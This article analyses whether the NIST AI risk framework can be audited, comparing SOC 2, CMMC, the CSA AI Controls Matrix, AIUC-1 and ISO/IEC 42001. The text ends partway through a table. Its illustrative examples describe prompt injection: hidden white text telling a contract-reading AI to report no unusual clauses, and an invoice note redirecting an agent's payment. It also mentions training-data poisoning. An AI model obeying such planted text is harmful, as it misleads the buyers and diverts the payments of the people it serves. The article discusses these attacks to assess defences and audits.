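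NIST had good reasons to leave the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It acknowledged a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and warned that people can game or oversimplify such measures. A single fairness threshold for every AI system would have made little sense, since a hiring tool and a weather model have almost nothing in common on fairness. Omitting fixed metrics and thresholds makes the framework usable by everyone, but it also prevents an auditor from using much of it as written.

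### MEASURE 2.11 rewritten for a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants and advances some of them to an interview. A version of MEASURE 2.11 that an auditor could use might read:

> Before releasing a new version of the ranking model, and every three months while that version is in use, the company calculates the share of applicants the tool advances, by sex and by race. It uses the latest three months of applications and includes every group with at least 100 applicants. If any group's share is below 80% of the highest group's share, the head of product cancels the release or withdraws the version within five working days. The company keeps the data and results for three years.

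The 80% figure comes from the "four-fifths rule" in the US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. The rest is invented, and another author could reasonably have made almost all of those choices differently.

| Choice | Rewritten criterion | MEASURE 2.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of applicants advanced | Open |
| Groups | Sex and race, at least 100 applicants each | Open |
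| Data | Latest three months of applications | Open |
| Threshold | 80% of the highest group's share | Open |
| Frequency | Before release, then every three months | Open |
| Owner | Head of product | Open |
| Response to a bad result | Cancel or withdraw within five working days | Open |
| Records | Data and results, kept for three years | Results only, no period |

Some of these choices are administrative. The three months could be six, and the owner could be the chief engineer. The minimum group size matters more, because in a group of 20 applicants a single decision moves the share by five percentage points, which makes the ratio mostly noise.

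The metric is the hardest choice. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply. Human recruiters judge 150 of the men and 80 of the women to be qualified. The tool gives these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants | 150 | 80 |
| Qualified applicants advanced | 105 (70%) | 56 (70%) |
| Unqualified applicants advanced | 15 of 250 (6%) | 13 of 220 (6%) |
| All applicants advanced | 120 (30%) | 69 (23%) |

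The tool advances 23% of all female applicants and 30% of all male applicants, a ratio of about 77%, so it fails the rewritten criterion. But qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of advancing, so the tool would pass with a ratio of 100% if the criterion compared only qualified applicants.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because a smaller share of the women counted as qualified, so a tool that advanced qualified men and women at the same rate, and unqualified men and women at the same rate, would still advance a smaller share of women overall. A vendor would prefer the second metric. An advocate for the applicants could answer that the recruiters who decided who was "qualified" may have been biased, in which case the second metric would not reveal the bias. More testing of the model wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what applicants are owed.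 NIST similarly says that analysis can show a trade-off between characteristics such as privacy and accuracy, but that resolving it depends on values.

Auditors who use the framework already fill in some of what NIST left open. Richard Jackson of EY told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors look to external frameworks but need to supplement them, either by themselves or with software developers. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit software company, described a stage before the examination, which she calls "scope negotiation", when the vendor considers its own AI risks. The vendor's conclusions later help determine the criteria.

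That is a reasonable way to start in a new field, but it weakens the case for relying on NIST's name. Under the PCAOB text, a company's own criteria don't get the presumption given to criteria from expert groups, so the auditor must check them against all four attributes. This would apply to every part of the rewritten criterion that decides whether the hiring tool passes. Other organisations have also written AI criteria, which may spare the auditor some of this work.

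### SOC 2 criteria are broad too

A defender of the framework could fairly object that this holds NIST to a higher standard than the AICPA. Accountants can already give opinions using criteria as broad as CC1.1, on integrity, and CC6.2, on removing users' credentials, because each company supplies its own precise controls. On this view, the paragraph about the hiring tool would be the vendor's control, and MEASURE 2.11, like the rest of the framework, could stay as it is.

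Existing attestation practice gives some support for using the NIST framework as audit criteria. SOC 2 auditors already work with risk tolerance, since CC3.1 requires a company to specify its objectives clearly enough to assess the risks to them, and one of its points of focus covers tolerances. The attestation standards also don't require every company to use the same measure. The PCAOB text gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by whether it resolved every complaint and another by the number of repeat purchases. Both sets of criteria can be suitable. In its separate examination for manufacturers and distributors, the AICPA also anticipates that a company may commit to its customers that it will conform with a NIST risk management framework.

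The objection holds for most of Govern and for the parts of Map that concern documents. But for the subcategories that matter most to a buyer, the comparison with SOC 2 is weaker than it seems.

CC6.2 sets no deadline for closing a former employee's account, but most auditors would agree, from decades of common practice in computer security, that one day is soon enough and 90 days is too long. If a hiring vendor proposes a fairness threshold of 80%, or 60%, or a different metric altogether, the auditor has much less to judge by. The four-fifths rule helps with hiring in the US, but there is no equivalent for a tool that summarises medical notes. CC6.2 also requires a result, which is that people who have left can't log in, whereas MEASURE 2.11 describes an activity, so a poor control could satisfy its wording more easily.

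The company's choices can also be less visible to customers under the NIST framework than under SOC 2. Customers have usually seen the commitments behind a SOC 2 report and can complain if the company breaks them, but a risk tolerance under MAP 1.5 can be an internal document that no customer reads. The company could raise its tolerance shortly before the audit and still have "determined and documented" it.

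Even disclosure might not produce enough pressure, because the customer isn't always the person who gets hurt. A business that buys hosting suffers from the downtime itself, so it will look for a stronger uptime commitment. An employer that buys a hiring tool may barely notice that the tool is unfair to some applicants, and the applicants have no contract with the vendor. NIST notes that the people an AI system may harm "are not always direct users of a system". Employers have legal and reputational reasons to care, but that pressure is less direct than a customer's interest in its own uptime.

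Borrowing more from SOC 2 would partly solve this problem. An AI report could be required to state each important tolerance, the company's reasons for it and the measured result. The buyer of contract software would then see 2% and 3% next to 20% and 15%, and would probably draw the right conclusion. An auditor could do this with the existing framework and a good set of description criteria. But disclosure would not set a minimum standard, which would require a regulator, an industry body or a powerful customer to decide how much risk is too much.

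### How SP 800-171 became auditable

The US defence department is such a customer. Its contractors often hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings of a vehicle part. In 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, which sets security requirements for protecting it. The department was enforcing Revision 2 in July 2026, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). That version has 110 requirements, some as terse as anything in the AI framework. The full text of requirement 3.1.8 is "Limit unsuccessful logon attempts."

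NIST added the missing assessment criteria in 2018 with SP 800-171A, which divides the 110 requirements into 320 assessment objectives. Requirement 3.1.8 has two objectives, which are to determine whether the company has defined a means of limiting failed logons and whether it has put that means into practice. Under SP 800-171A, assessors can gather evidence by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the mechanism. If a contractor's policy locks an account after five wrong passwords, the assessor can read the policy, ask an administrator how it works and then enter a wrong password five times to see whether the account locks.

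SP 800-171A replaces one vague instruction with two yes-or-no questions, but the contractor still picks the limit on attempts. An assessor judging only on the wording of the two objectives would find it hard to fail a contractor that allowed 500 attempts. Revision 3, from 2024, makes many such gaps explicit as "organization-defined parameters", and in April 2025 the defence department, as the customer, began to set them itself by publishing the values it wanted.

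Having assessment procedures did not ensure that anyone used them, and for years defense contractors largely vouched for their own compliance. In response, the Department of Defense started the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019. It has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, which contractors assess themselves. Level 2 has the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, which either the contractor or an independent assessor checks, depending on the contract. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for protecting against advanced attackers, which government assessors check.

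Level 2 scoring leaves little room for interpretation. The assessor marks a requirement as met only if the contractor satisfies all its applicable objectives. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. A contractor with no multi-factor authentication at all loses five points. Because many requirements are worth more than one point, the lowest possible score is minus 203. A contractor with at least 88 points can get a conditional status if its remaining gaps are minor, and then has 180 days to close them. A final status lasts three years, and a senior company official must affirm continued compliance every year.

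The rollout has gone less smoothly. Phase 1, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors to get an independent assessment. The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026 (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). The self-assessments stayed in place. SC Media attributed the decision to government research suggesting that the rules would drive many businesses out of defence work, and reported an estimated cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion.

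Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, stressed that contractors still had to protect the information, and quoted the head of one service provider saying the programme was not dead. At the end of August, SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported that the review was still under way. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents had a Level 2 certification or were still working towards one. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors.

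The suspension was about cost and readiness, and there is no sign that assessors had found SP 800-171 too vague. Self-assessment also seems to let contractors claim compliance they can't prove. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two surveys of contractors with the same finding, which its headline states. Both surveys came from companies that sell compliance products or services to contractors and so have an interest in that conclusion. It is still plausible, because a company can sincerely believe it meets a requirement without having records that would convince an assessor.

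### What the same treatment would do for the AI framework

NIST could write a counterpart to SP 800-171A for the AI framework. For MEASURE 2.11 the assessor might determine whether the company has:

- defined the groups and the measures of fairness for the system
- defined a threshold for each measure, with reasons
- defined how often it will test
- tested that often, using those measures
- documented the results
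- acted on any result that missed the threshold.

Two assessors would usually agree on these points. At SP 800-171A's ratio of objectives to requirements, the 72 subcategories would produce about 210 objectives, a manageable number. Writing them would solve most of the measurability problem.

It would not solve the problem of the lax tolerance, because the company would still define the threshold. The defence department could set the values for passwords because it was the customer, it knew what it was protecting and a stolen drawing does similar damage whichever contractor loses it. No single buyer is in that position in AI, and the damage from an error varies with the use. Separate values for uses such as hiring, lending or contract review seem more realistic than one list for everything. CMMC also shows how long such a scheme can take. Ten years passed between the publication of SP 800-171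 and the start of Phase 1, even though security experts broadly agreed on the subject.

NIST's Playbook, a companion to the AI framework, is not a substitute for audit criteria. In the section on the Measure function, NIST suggests questions for a company to answer in its documentation, including what testing, "if any", it has done to find errors and limitations. The question is useful to a team that wants to improve, but a company could truthfully answer "none" without failing any requirement. NIST also lets companies choose which suggestions to follow.

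### The Cybersecurity Framework and NIST's newer AI work

The Cybersecurity Framework, first published in 2014, is the NIST publication most like the AI framework. It too is voluntary and organises outcomes into functions, categories and subcategories. Version 2.0, from 2024, has 106 subcategories, such as one on maintaining an inventory of hardware. NIST doesn't certify companies against it and has not given it a scored set of assessment objectives like those for SP 800-171. After more than ten years, companies still use it mainly to organise their security work and compare their current security with their goals. If the AI framework develops in the same way, companies will often cite it but seldom have audits based on it alone.

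The Cybersecurity Framework can be audited indirectly. NIST publishes references that link its subcategories to SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal systems. SP 800-53A gives procedures for assessing those controls, so an auditor can trace a broad outcome to controls that can be tested. The AI framework has no equivalent catalogue for most of its subjects. For example, no control in SP 800-53 specifies how to test whether a model treats groups of people fairly.

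Two newer NIST projects could fill part of this gap. The Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence and protection against attackers who use AI. Companies can use it to decide which security outcomes to prioritise. As a profile, however, it consists of outcomes and considerations, so an auditor would still need procedures and pass marks from elsewhere.

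The control overlays are more promising. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. Each overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls adjusted for a particular kind of system, so assessors could adapt the procedures in SP 800-53A. An auditor examining MEASURE 2.7, which covers security and resilience, might then have nearly everything needed, from the outcome down to the individual test.

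Both projects, however, cover security, the part of AI risk that SOC 2 auditors already handle best. Neither would give auditors a metric for assessing a hiring tool under MEASURE 2.11, or a threshold for deciding whether contract software that misses 20% of indemnity clauses misses too many.

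## AI criteria that auditors can use instead

Auditors can examine a company's AI against criteria from other organizations, even though NIST hasn't turned its framework into criteria. The AICPA has drafted AI additions to SOC 2. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a long list of AI controls that accountants can add to a SOC 2 examination. A start-up runs AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI.

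SOC 2 with the Alliance's controls added comes closest to what the bank wants, because it ends in an accountant's opinion and the auditor must report a failure to meet an AI criterion. ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps most with the NIST framework, and AIUC-1 probably gives the best evidence of how a product behaves. All three are easier to audit than the NIST text, but none specifies how many indemnity clauses contract software may miss.

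### The AICPA's draft criteria

The AICPA published a draft of new Trust Services Criteria in late October 2026. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some that companies no longer need and add requirements in neglected areas. According to KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, the new criteria would apply only to SOC 2 and SOC 3, whereas the present ones are also used in other examinations, such as the AICPA's examination of cybersecurity programmes.

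The working group behind the draft is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. A Type 2 examination covering the twelve months from that date would produce a report in early 2029, but companies could adopt the criteria sooner. The AICPA is also consulting on the criteria for describing a system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

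The AI material consists of new points of focus on seven subjects. The examples below are invented. The NIST column shows the closest match in the framework and is not a mapping by the AICPA.

| Subject | What a vendor of contract software might do | Nearest NIST subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Name an executive who approves each use of AI | GOVERN 2.1 |
| Model monitoring | Check monthly whether the tool misses more clauses than it did at release | MEASURE 2.4 |
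| Prompt manipulation | Test whether hidden text in a contract can change the tool's answer | MEASURE 2.7 |
| Data poisoning | Check the origin of training contracts, in case someone planted misleading ones | MEASURE 2.7 |
| Disclosure of AI-generated outputs | Label summaries that the AI wrote | MEASURE 2.8 |
| Management of training data | Record which customers let the vendor train on their contracts | MEASURE 2.10 |
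| Automated decision-making | Have a lawyer confirm before the tool rejects a contract | MAP 3.5 |

The list is sensible and covers several of the risks a buyer would raise first. But Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that points of focus are optional, so the auditor only has to determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

Suppose a supplier attempts prompt manipulation by sending the bank a contract with a line of white text on a white background that instructs any AI reading it to report no unusual clauses. The vendor of the contract software has no control against this. Its auditor reads the new point of focus and asks about the missing control. The vendor answers that the tool can open only one contract at a time and can't send anything out, so the hidden text could not expose another customer's data. The auditor may well accept that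 the vendor meets the security criteria.

The bank would still get a wrong answer about its contract. That is a failure of processing integrity, which the vendor would not have to address if it left that category out of its report. The auditor's opinion would be clean, and its wording would not show that the vendor had no defence against hidden text. To find out, the bank would have to read the list of controls and notice that one was missing.

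Points of focus also can't extend SOC 2 to new subjects such as fairness, because each one only illustrates an existing criterion. The point on automated decisions might lead an auditor to ask how a hiring tool treats women, but only as far as the answer bears on the vendor's commitments.

The AICPA had reasonable grounds for this choice. Many companies with SOC 2 reports use little AI, so new AI criteria would be irrelevant to them. Points of focus are also easier to update than criteria, and the AICPA updated them in 2022. Attacks on language models change quickly, so a criterion about a particular attack could be out of date before the first report that uses it.

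Optional points can still change what auditors do. Forvis Mazars (2024) described the 2022 revisions as additional considerations for judging whether controls are suitably designed, while Wolf & Company treated them as requirements. An auditor who ignored prompt manipulation after 2027 would have difficulty defending that decision if it later harmed a customer. The draft will therefore probably add AI controls to thousands of SOC 2 reports at little extra cost, but a vendor that wants to avoid the subject will still be able to.

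Auditors can use the existing SOC 2 criteria before the new criteria take effect. Baker Tilly already advises companies to fit AI risks into the existing criteria, using the COSO principles behind the first five series. For example, a company could treat a drop in a model's accuracy as one of the risks it assesses under CC3.

### SOC 2 with additional criteria

A company can ask its SOC 2 auditor to examine it against additional criteria in the same report. Accountants often call this "SOC 2+". Health-care companies use it to add the requirements of HITRUST, a security framework for their sector, and cloud companies to add the Cloud Security Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix.

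Additional criteria are stronger than points of focus because the auditor has to reach a conclusion on each one. If the contract-software vendor had added a criterion on prompt manipulation but had no control for it, the auditor could not dismiss the gap just because the vendor met the security criteria in other ways. The auditor would probably qualify the opinion, and the bank would see why.

The obvious source of AI criteria is the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. The Alliance built it on its Cloud Controls Matrix, which has 197 controls in 17 domains, and added a domain on model security. Much of the AI matrix therefore covers ordinary cloud security, such as encryption and staff laptops, and overlaps with what a SOC 2 auditor tests.

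Control AIS-09 deals with the hidden text. It requires a company to validate, filter, modify or block input "against adversarial patterns, failure patterns and unwanted behaviour", in line with its own policies and the law. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor of a company that develops models verifies that the company has technical defences against such input. The auditor also checks that it regularly holds red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers, and uses the findings to improve the defences.

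These guidelines supply much of what the NIST framework lacks. The steps for AIS-04, on secure development, closely resemble a SOC 2 auditor's test of whether IT closed the accounts of departing staff. They work like this:

1. The auditor obtains a list of every model that the company developed or changed during the period.
2. The auditor compares the list with other records, such as logs of training runs, to see whether any model is missing.
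3. The auditor selects a sample of models from the list.
4. For each model in the sample, the auditor confirms that the company tested it against attacks, evaluated data privacy and assessed bias before release.

Suppose a hiring-software vendor's register lists nine versions of its ranking model, but the training logs contain a tenth, which the vendor released and nobody assessed for bias. An auditor who followed these steps would find the tenth version, and so would most other auditors. MEASURE 2.11 also requires an evaluation of bias, but NIST gives no procedure for finding a version missing from the register.

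However, the steps are like MEASURE 2.11 in that they require an assessment of bias but set no limit on the result. AIS-05 requires a testing strategy with criteria for accepting new systems and versions, but the company writes those criteria.

The controls in the matrix also vary in detail. The whole text of AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents," which is as terse as anything in SP 800-171, and an auditor would depend heavily on the guidelines to apply it. The Alliance expects auditors to use professional judgement and adapt the procedures as the technology changes. This is realistic, but auditors could reach different results.

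The matrix is fairly easy to map to the NIST framework, and the Alliance publishes a mapping. For control A&A-04, on compliance, the guidelines tell the auditor to check alignment with "emerging AI regulations" and give the EU's AI Act and the NIST framework as examples. But the NIST framework is not a regulation, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about what alignment with it means. A SOC 2+ report would be much clearer if it covered named controls from the matrix and omitted that phrase.

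The size of the matrix is a practical obstacle. A SOC 2 report on security alone covers 33 criteria, and few small vendors would pay to add the matrix's 247 controls. They will want to select some, and could select only those they already meet. The Cloud Security Alliance reduces this problem by giving separate guidance for different roles. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, for example, is for companies that use AI services from others. An auditor could start from all the controls for the vendor's role and require a reason for each omission, as SOC 2 already does within a category.

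There is still a case for additional criteria, because the AI content in the AICPA's October draft is optional. In August 2026 the Alliance noted that the AICPA had proposed nothing on AI. That is no longer true, and the Alliance had an interest in saying it because it promotes its own matrix.

Companies can also use the matrix without an accountant, through STAR for AI, the AI part of the Alliance's public registry of security assessments. A company can enter the registry by answering the Alliance's questionnaire about itself. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and since June 2026 listed companies have been able to display an AIUC-1 certificate too, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026). Because listings can rest on different evidence, a buyer who sees that a vendor is "in STAR" needs to open the entry to check whether anyone independent examined the company's AI.

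### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that its promoters call the SOC 2 of that field. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

The standard has about 50 requirements, but the exact number depends on the version and on who is counting. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, while Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) counted 51 in March and mentioned that an update had merged two. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so it can respond to a new kind of attack within months, whereas the SOC 2 criteria date from 2017. But two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements,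 so a buyer needs to know which version each was certified against.

AIUC-1 certification combines an audit with tests of the product. An auditor reviews the company's operational, legal and technical controls once a year. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that AIUC itself runs the technical tests and repeats them every quarter between audits. The audit-software company Fieldguide's certification involved thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, according to Bramwell's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

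Suppose a company sells an agent that pays invoices. An attacker sends it an invoice with a note in small print, telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. A SOC 2 auditor might read the company's policy on changes to bank details and check a sample of past changes. A tester can send the agent 500 such invoices, in different wordings and languages, and count how often it pays the wrong account. That count is direct evidence of the agent's behaviour, which a buyer cares about more than a policy. The test covers only the attacks the testers thought of, but they can add more when they repeat it each quarter.

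Someone still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, for example whether an agent that paid the wrong account 3 times in 500 should pass. The certificate alone can't show whether a product passed easily or barely, so a buyer should ask for the failure rates in the latest tests and the rate at which the agent would not have been certified.

Zeltser, a security executive, raises two further problems with what the certificate covers. First, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. A vendor could certify an agent that answers customers' questions and sell another that issues refunds. Second, some requirements in the safety and society domains involve judgement, and documents alone can satisfy them. In those domains, AIUC-1 may be no more demanding than MEASURE 2.11 read literally.

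Bramwell's article on Fieldguide describes AIUC-1 as a way to "operationalize" the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and two catalogues of attacks. This is partly true. AIUC-1's tests fit well under MEASURE 2.7, on security, and MEASURE 2.6, on safety. But the NIST framework also concerns how an organisation chooses, approves and retires all its AI systems, and a certificate for one agent provides little evidence about that. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, presents it as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001.

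### The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC

On 19 October 2026, shortly before the draft criteria appeared, the AICPA announced a partnership with AIUC. The partners call their AI assurance certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. It is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

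The partnership matters because the AICPA owns SOC 2, which buyers already know how to request. A vendor whose AI agent pays invoices could get one package in which an accountant examines who can access the system and testers try to trick the agent. The bank would get answers to more of its questions from the package than from either part alone.

If the accountant's opinion covers the AIUC-1 requirements, a vendor that fails one could get a qualified opinion, and the report could list the tests and their results. If the buyer gets an ordinary SOC 2 report with a separate certificate, the opinion will provide no assurance about AI, and the two documents may not cover the same product. The partners' use of the word "certification" weakly suggests the second arrangement.

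The AICPA now has two AI projects, one for SOC 2 reports in general and one for AI agents. Neither uses the NIST framework as its criteria. The profession seems to have concluded that writing or borrowing auditable requirements is easier than auditing NIST's outcomes directly, which is probably right for most of the Measure function.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the oldest of the four and the closest to the NIST framework in scope. It comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which develop standards through committees of national experts, with rounds of comments and votes. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. Its structure is similar to that of ISO/IEC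 27001, the widely used standard for information security.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and a company must meet all of them to get a certificate. For the vendor of contract software, they would work roughly as follows:

- Clause 4 (context): the vendor defines which parts of its business and which AI systems the management system covers, and who has an interest in them.
- Clause 5 (leadership): senior managers adopt an AI policy and give people responsibility for it.
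- Clause 6 (planning): the vendor decides which risks are acceptable, assesses the risks of its tool, chooses controls and sets objectives. It also needs a process for assessing the tool's consequences for individuals, groups and society.
- Clause 7 (support): the vendor provides money, competent staff and proper records.
- Clause 8 (operation): the vendor carries out the plans and repeats the assessments at planned intervals or after major changes.
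- Clause 9 (performance evaluation): the vendor measures results, audits itself and has senior managers review the system.
- Clause 10 (improvement): when something goes wrong, the vendor corrects it and deals with the cause.

ISO/IEC 42001 states its requirements with the word "shall", so an auditor can conclude that a company has not met one. In that respect it is much better suited to an audit than the NIST framework, even where the two cover the same subject.

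The standard also has an Annex A with 38 controls, grouped under subjects such as the AI life cycle, data, information for users, and suppliers. A company doesn't have to adopt them all. It first decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then checks them against Annex A for omissions. It records the result in a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each Annex A control. Control Institute's *Audit Criteria* describes the same arrangement for ISO/IEC 27001, where the criteria are the clauses plus the controls the company selected.

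For example, a law firm that only uses contract software from others could exclude the controls on developing AI, but the vendor that builds the software could not plausibly do so. The vendor's auditor would read the statement and challenge any exclusion that lacked a good reason. An accountant who built a report on NIST subcategories could copy this approach to guard against the cherry-picking that the NIST framework permits.

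### How a certificate differs from an opinion

A certification body audits the company in two stages. In the first, the auditors read the company's documents, including the statement of applicability, and decide whether it is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and check records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. A failure to meet a requirement is called a "nonconformity". The company must correct any major nonconformity before it can get the certificate, but for a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is usually enough.

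The certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the system, and does a fuller audit before renewal. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops meeting the requirements.

Many certification bodies for this standard are accounting firms, so the same firm may offer both kinds of work. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits these bodies. It granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba's announcement, *Sensiba Achieves Provisional AIUC-1 Auditor Accreditation*. Schellman says it was the first to receive one. The accounting firm Aprio followed in July 2026, according to *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026).

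The buyer gets a certificate, which has much less detail than a SOC 2 report. Suppose the contract-software vendor requires staff to test every new version before release, but one of the ten versions it released during the year went out untested. A Type 2 SOC 2 report that covered this rule would list the deviation, one release in ten, and the bank could ask what happened. A certification auditor who found the same lapse would probably record a minor nonconformity and accept the vendor's plan to prevent a repeat. The vendor would get or keep its certificate, and the bank would see a page or two with the vendor's name, the scope, the standard and the expiry date.

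A Type 2 opinion covers a period that has ended, such as the year to September, whereas a certificate remains valid for years after it is issued, on the assumption that a sound management system will deal with whatever changes. If the vendor replaced its language model a month after the audit, the certificate would remain valid while the new model went through the vendor's own process. That is reasonable for a certificate about management, but the certificate is not a test of the new model.

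An accountant can also qualify an opinion, for example by giving a clean opinion on everything except model testing, but a certification body can only issue the certificate or withhold it. This makes certificates easy to check and compare, but less detailed. A bank that wants more detail can ask the vendor for its statement of applicability and latest audit report, though the vendor doesn't have to share them.

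An accountant could in principle use ISO/IEC 42001 as criteria for an attestation. The standard went through expert committees and public comment, and anyone can buy it, so it probably qualifies as both suitable and available. An accountant could add its requirements to a SOC 2 examination and report the tests and results. A vendor that already has a certificate might not want to pay for that too, unless large customers insisted.

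### How much of the NIST framework a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 covers the NIST framework's Govern function well. Its clauses on leadership, competence and records cover the same matters as GOVERN 2.1 on roles, and the internal audits and management reviews it requires go further than NIST's text. Its assessment of consequences for people and society corresponds to much of Map, and its treatment of risks corresponds to much of Manage. NIST's online resource centre hosts a "crosswalk", a table that matches the two documents item by item.

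The Measure function is again the weak part. Under one Annex A control, the company defines how it will verify and validate an AI system and what criteria it will use. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the two vendors whose tools miss 3% and 15% of indemnity clauses could both hold certificates.

A company with this certificate can fairly claim that it has a process for managing AI risk and that outsiders have checked whether it follows the process. That is the weakest meaning of "NIST compliant". The certificate also gives some evidence for the stronger claim that the process works, but it doesn't show that any particular AI system is safe.

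### The four compared

| | AICPA draft criteria | SOC 2 with AI Controls Matrix | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | AICPA working group | Cloud Security Alliance, for the added criteria | AIUC, with a consortium | International standards bodies |
| Subject | A service organisation's system | The same, plus AI controls | One or more AI agents | An organisation's management of AI |
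| AI content | Optional points of focus | Binding where the company includes it | About 50 requirements, plus tests | Binding clauses; 38 controls to choose from |
| Who audits | Certified public accountant | Certified public accountant | Authorised auditor; AIUC runs the tests | Certification body |
| Result | Opinion, with tests and results | Opinion, with tests and results | Certificate | Certificate |
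| Frequency | Usually yearly | Usually yearly | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | Three years, with yearly surveillance |
| Best match with NIST | Parts of all four functions | Govern and the security parts of Measure | Safety and security parts of Measure | Govern, Map and Manage |
| Status, early December 2026 | Open for comment | Usable now | In use; joint AICPA offering in pilot | In use |

Good adoption figures are scarce. Most figures cited for AIUC-1 describe its consortium, the security executives who advise on the standard. Schellman reported more than 60 members when it became the first auditor, and KPMG reported more than 250 when it obtained a certificate for one of its own agents. Interest has grown rapidly, but an executive can join the consortium without certifying anything.

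Some well-known AI companies have received AIUC-1 certificates. KPMG names the customer-service company Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and Cursor and Lovable, which make tools for writing software. The finance software company BlackLine received its certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). More auditors are becoming available too, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation for AIUC-1 that same month. This suggests that vendors see a commercial benefit in the certificate. It is too early to tell whether certified agents cause fewer losses than others, which would be much better evidence that the standard works.

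Some vendors already have several of these documents. Fieldguide, for example, has an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a Type 2 SOC 2 report. Together they give a buyer the fullest information now available, covering the agent, the management of AI and the security of the system. But the buyer has to check that all three documents cover the product it wants, and that the agent in the AIUC-1 certificate runs on the system in the SOC 2 report.

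The bank can also supply the missing threshold without waiting for a better standard, by asking the vendor to promise all its customers that the tool will miss no more than 2% of indemnity clauses in a specified set of test contracts. That promise would be a service commitment. If the vendor also included processing integrity in its SOC 2 report, the auditor would have to consider whether the vendor's controls were good enough to keep the promise. The bank would then have an opinion on the AI risk it cares about most, based on criteria that accountants already have. A vendor might well refuse, particularly if another firm owns the model and can change it without notice.

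## Describing the AI system and setting the limits of the audit

A SOC 2 opinion covers only the system that management describes, so a company that sells an AI product has to decide what that system includes. This is hardest when the product runs on another firm's model.

Suppose a vendor sells an AI customer-service agent to online shops. A shopper writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The vendor's software looks up the order and assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, the shop's refund policy, the order and the shopper's message. It sends the prompt to a model that another company runs, and the model returns a request to refund $60. The software checks that the amount is below the shop's $100 limit and issues the refund. Requests above the limit go to a shop employee.

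### What management must describe

The AICPA's nine description criteria date from 2018, before products like this existed. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Criterion | Subject | What the vendor might write |
|---|---|---|
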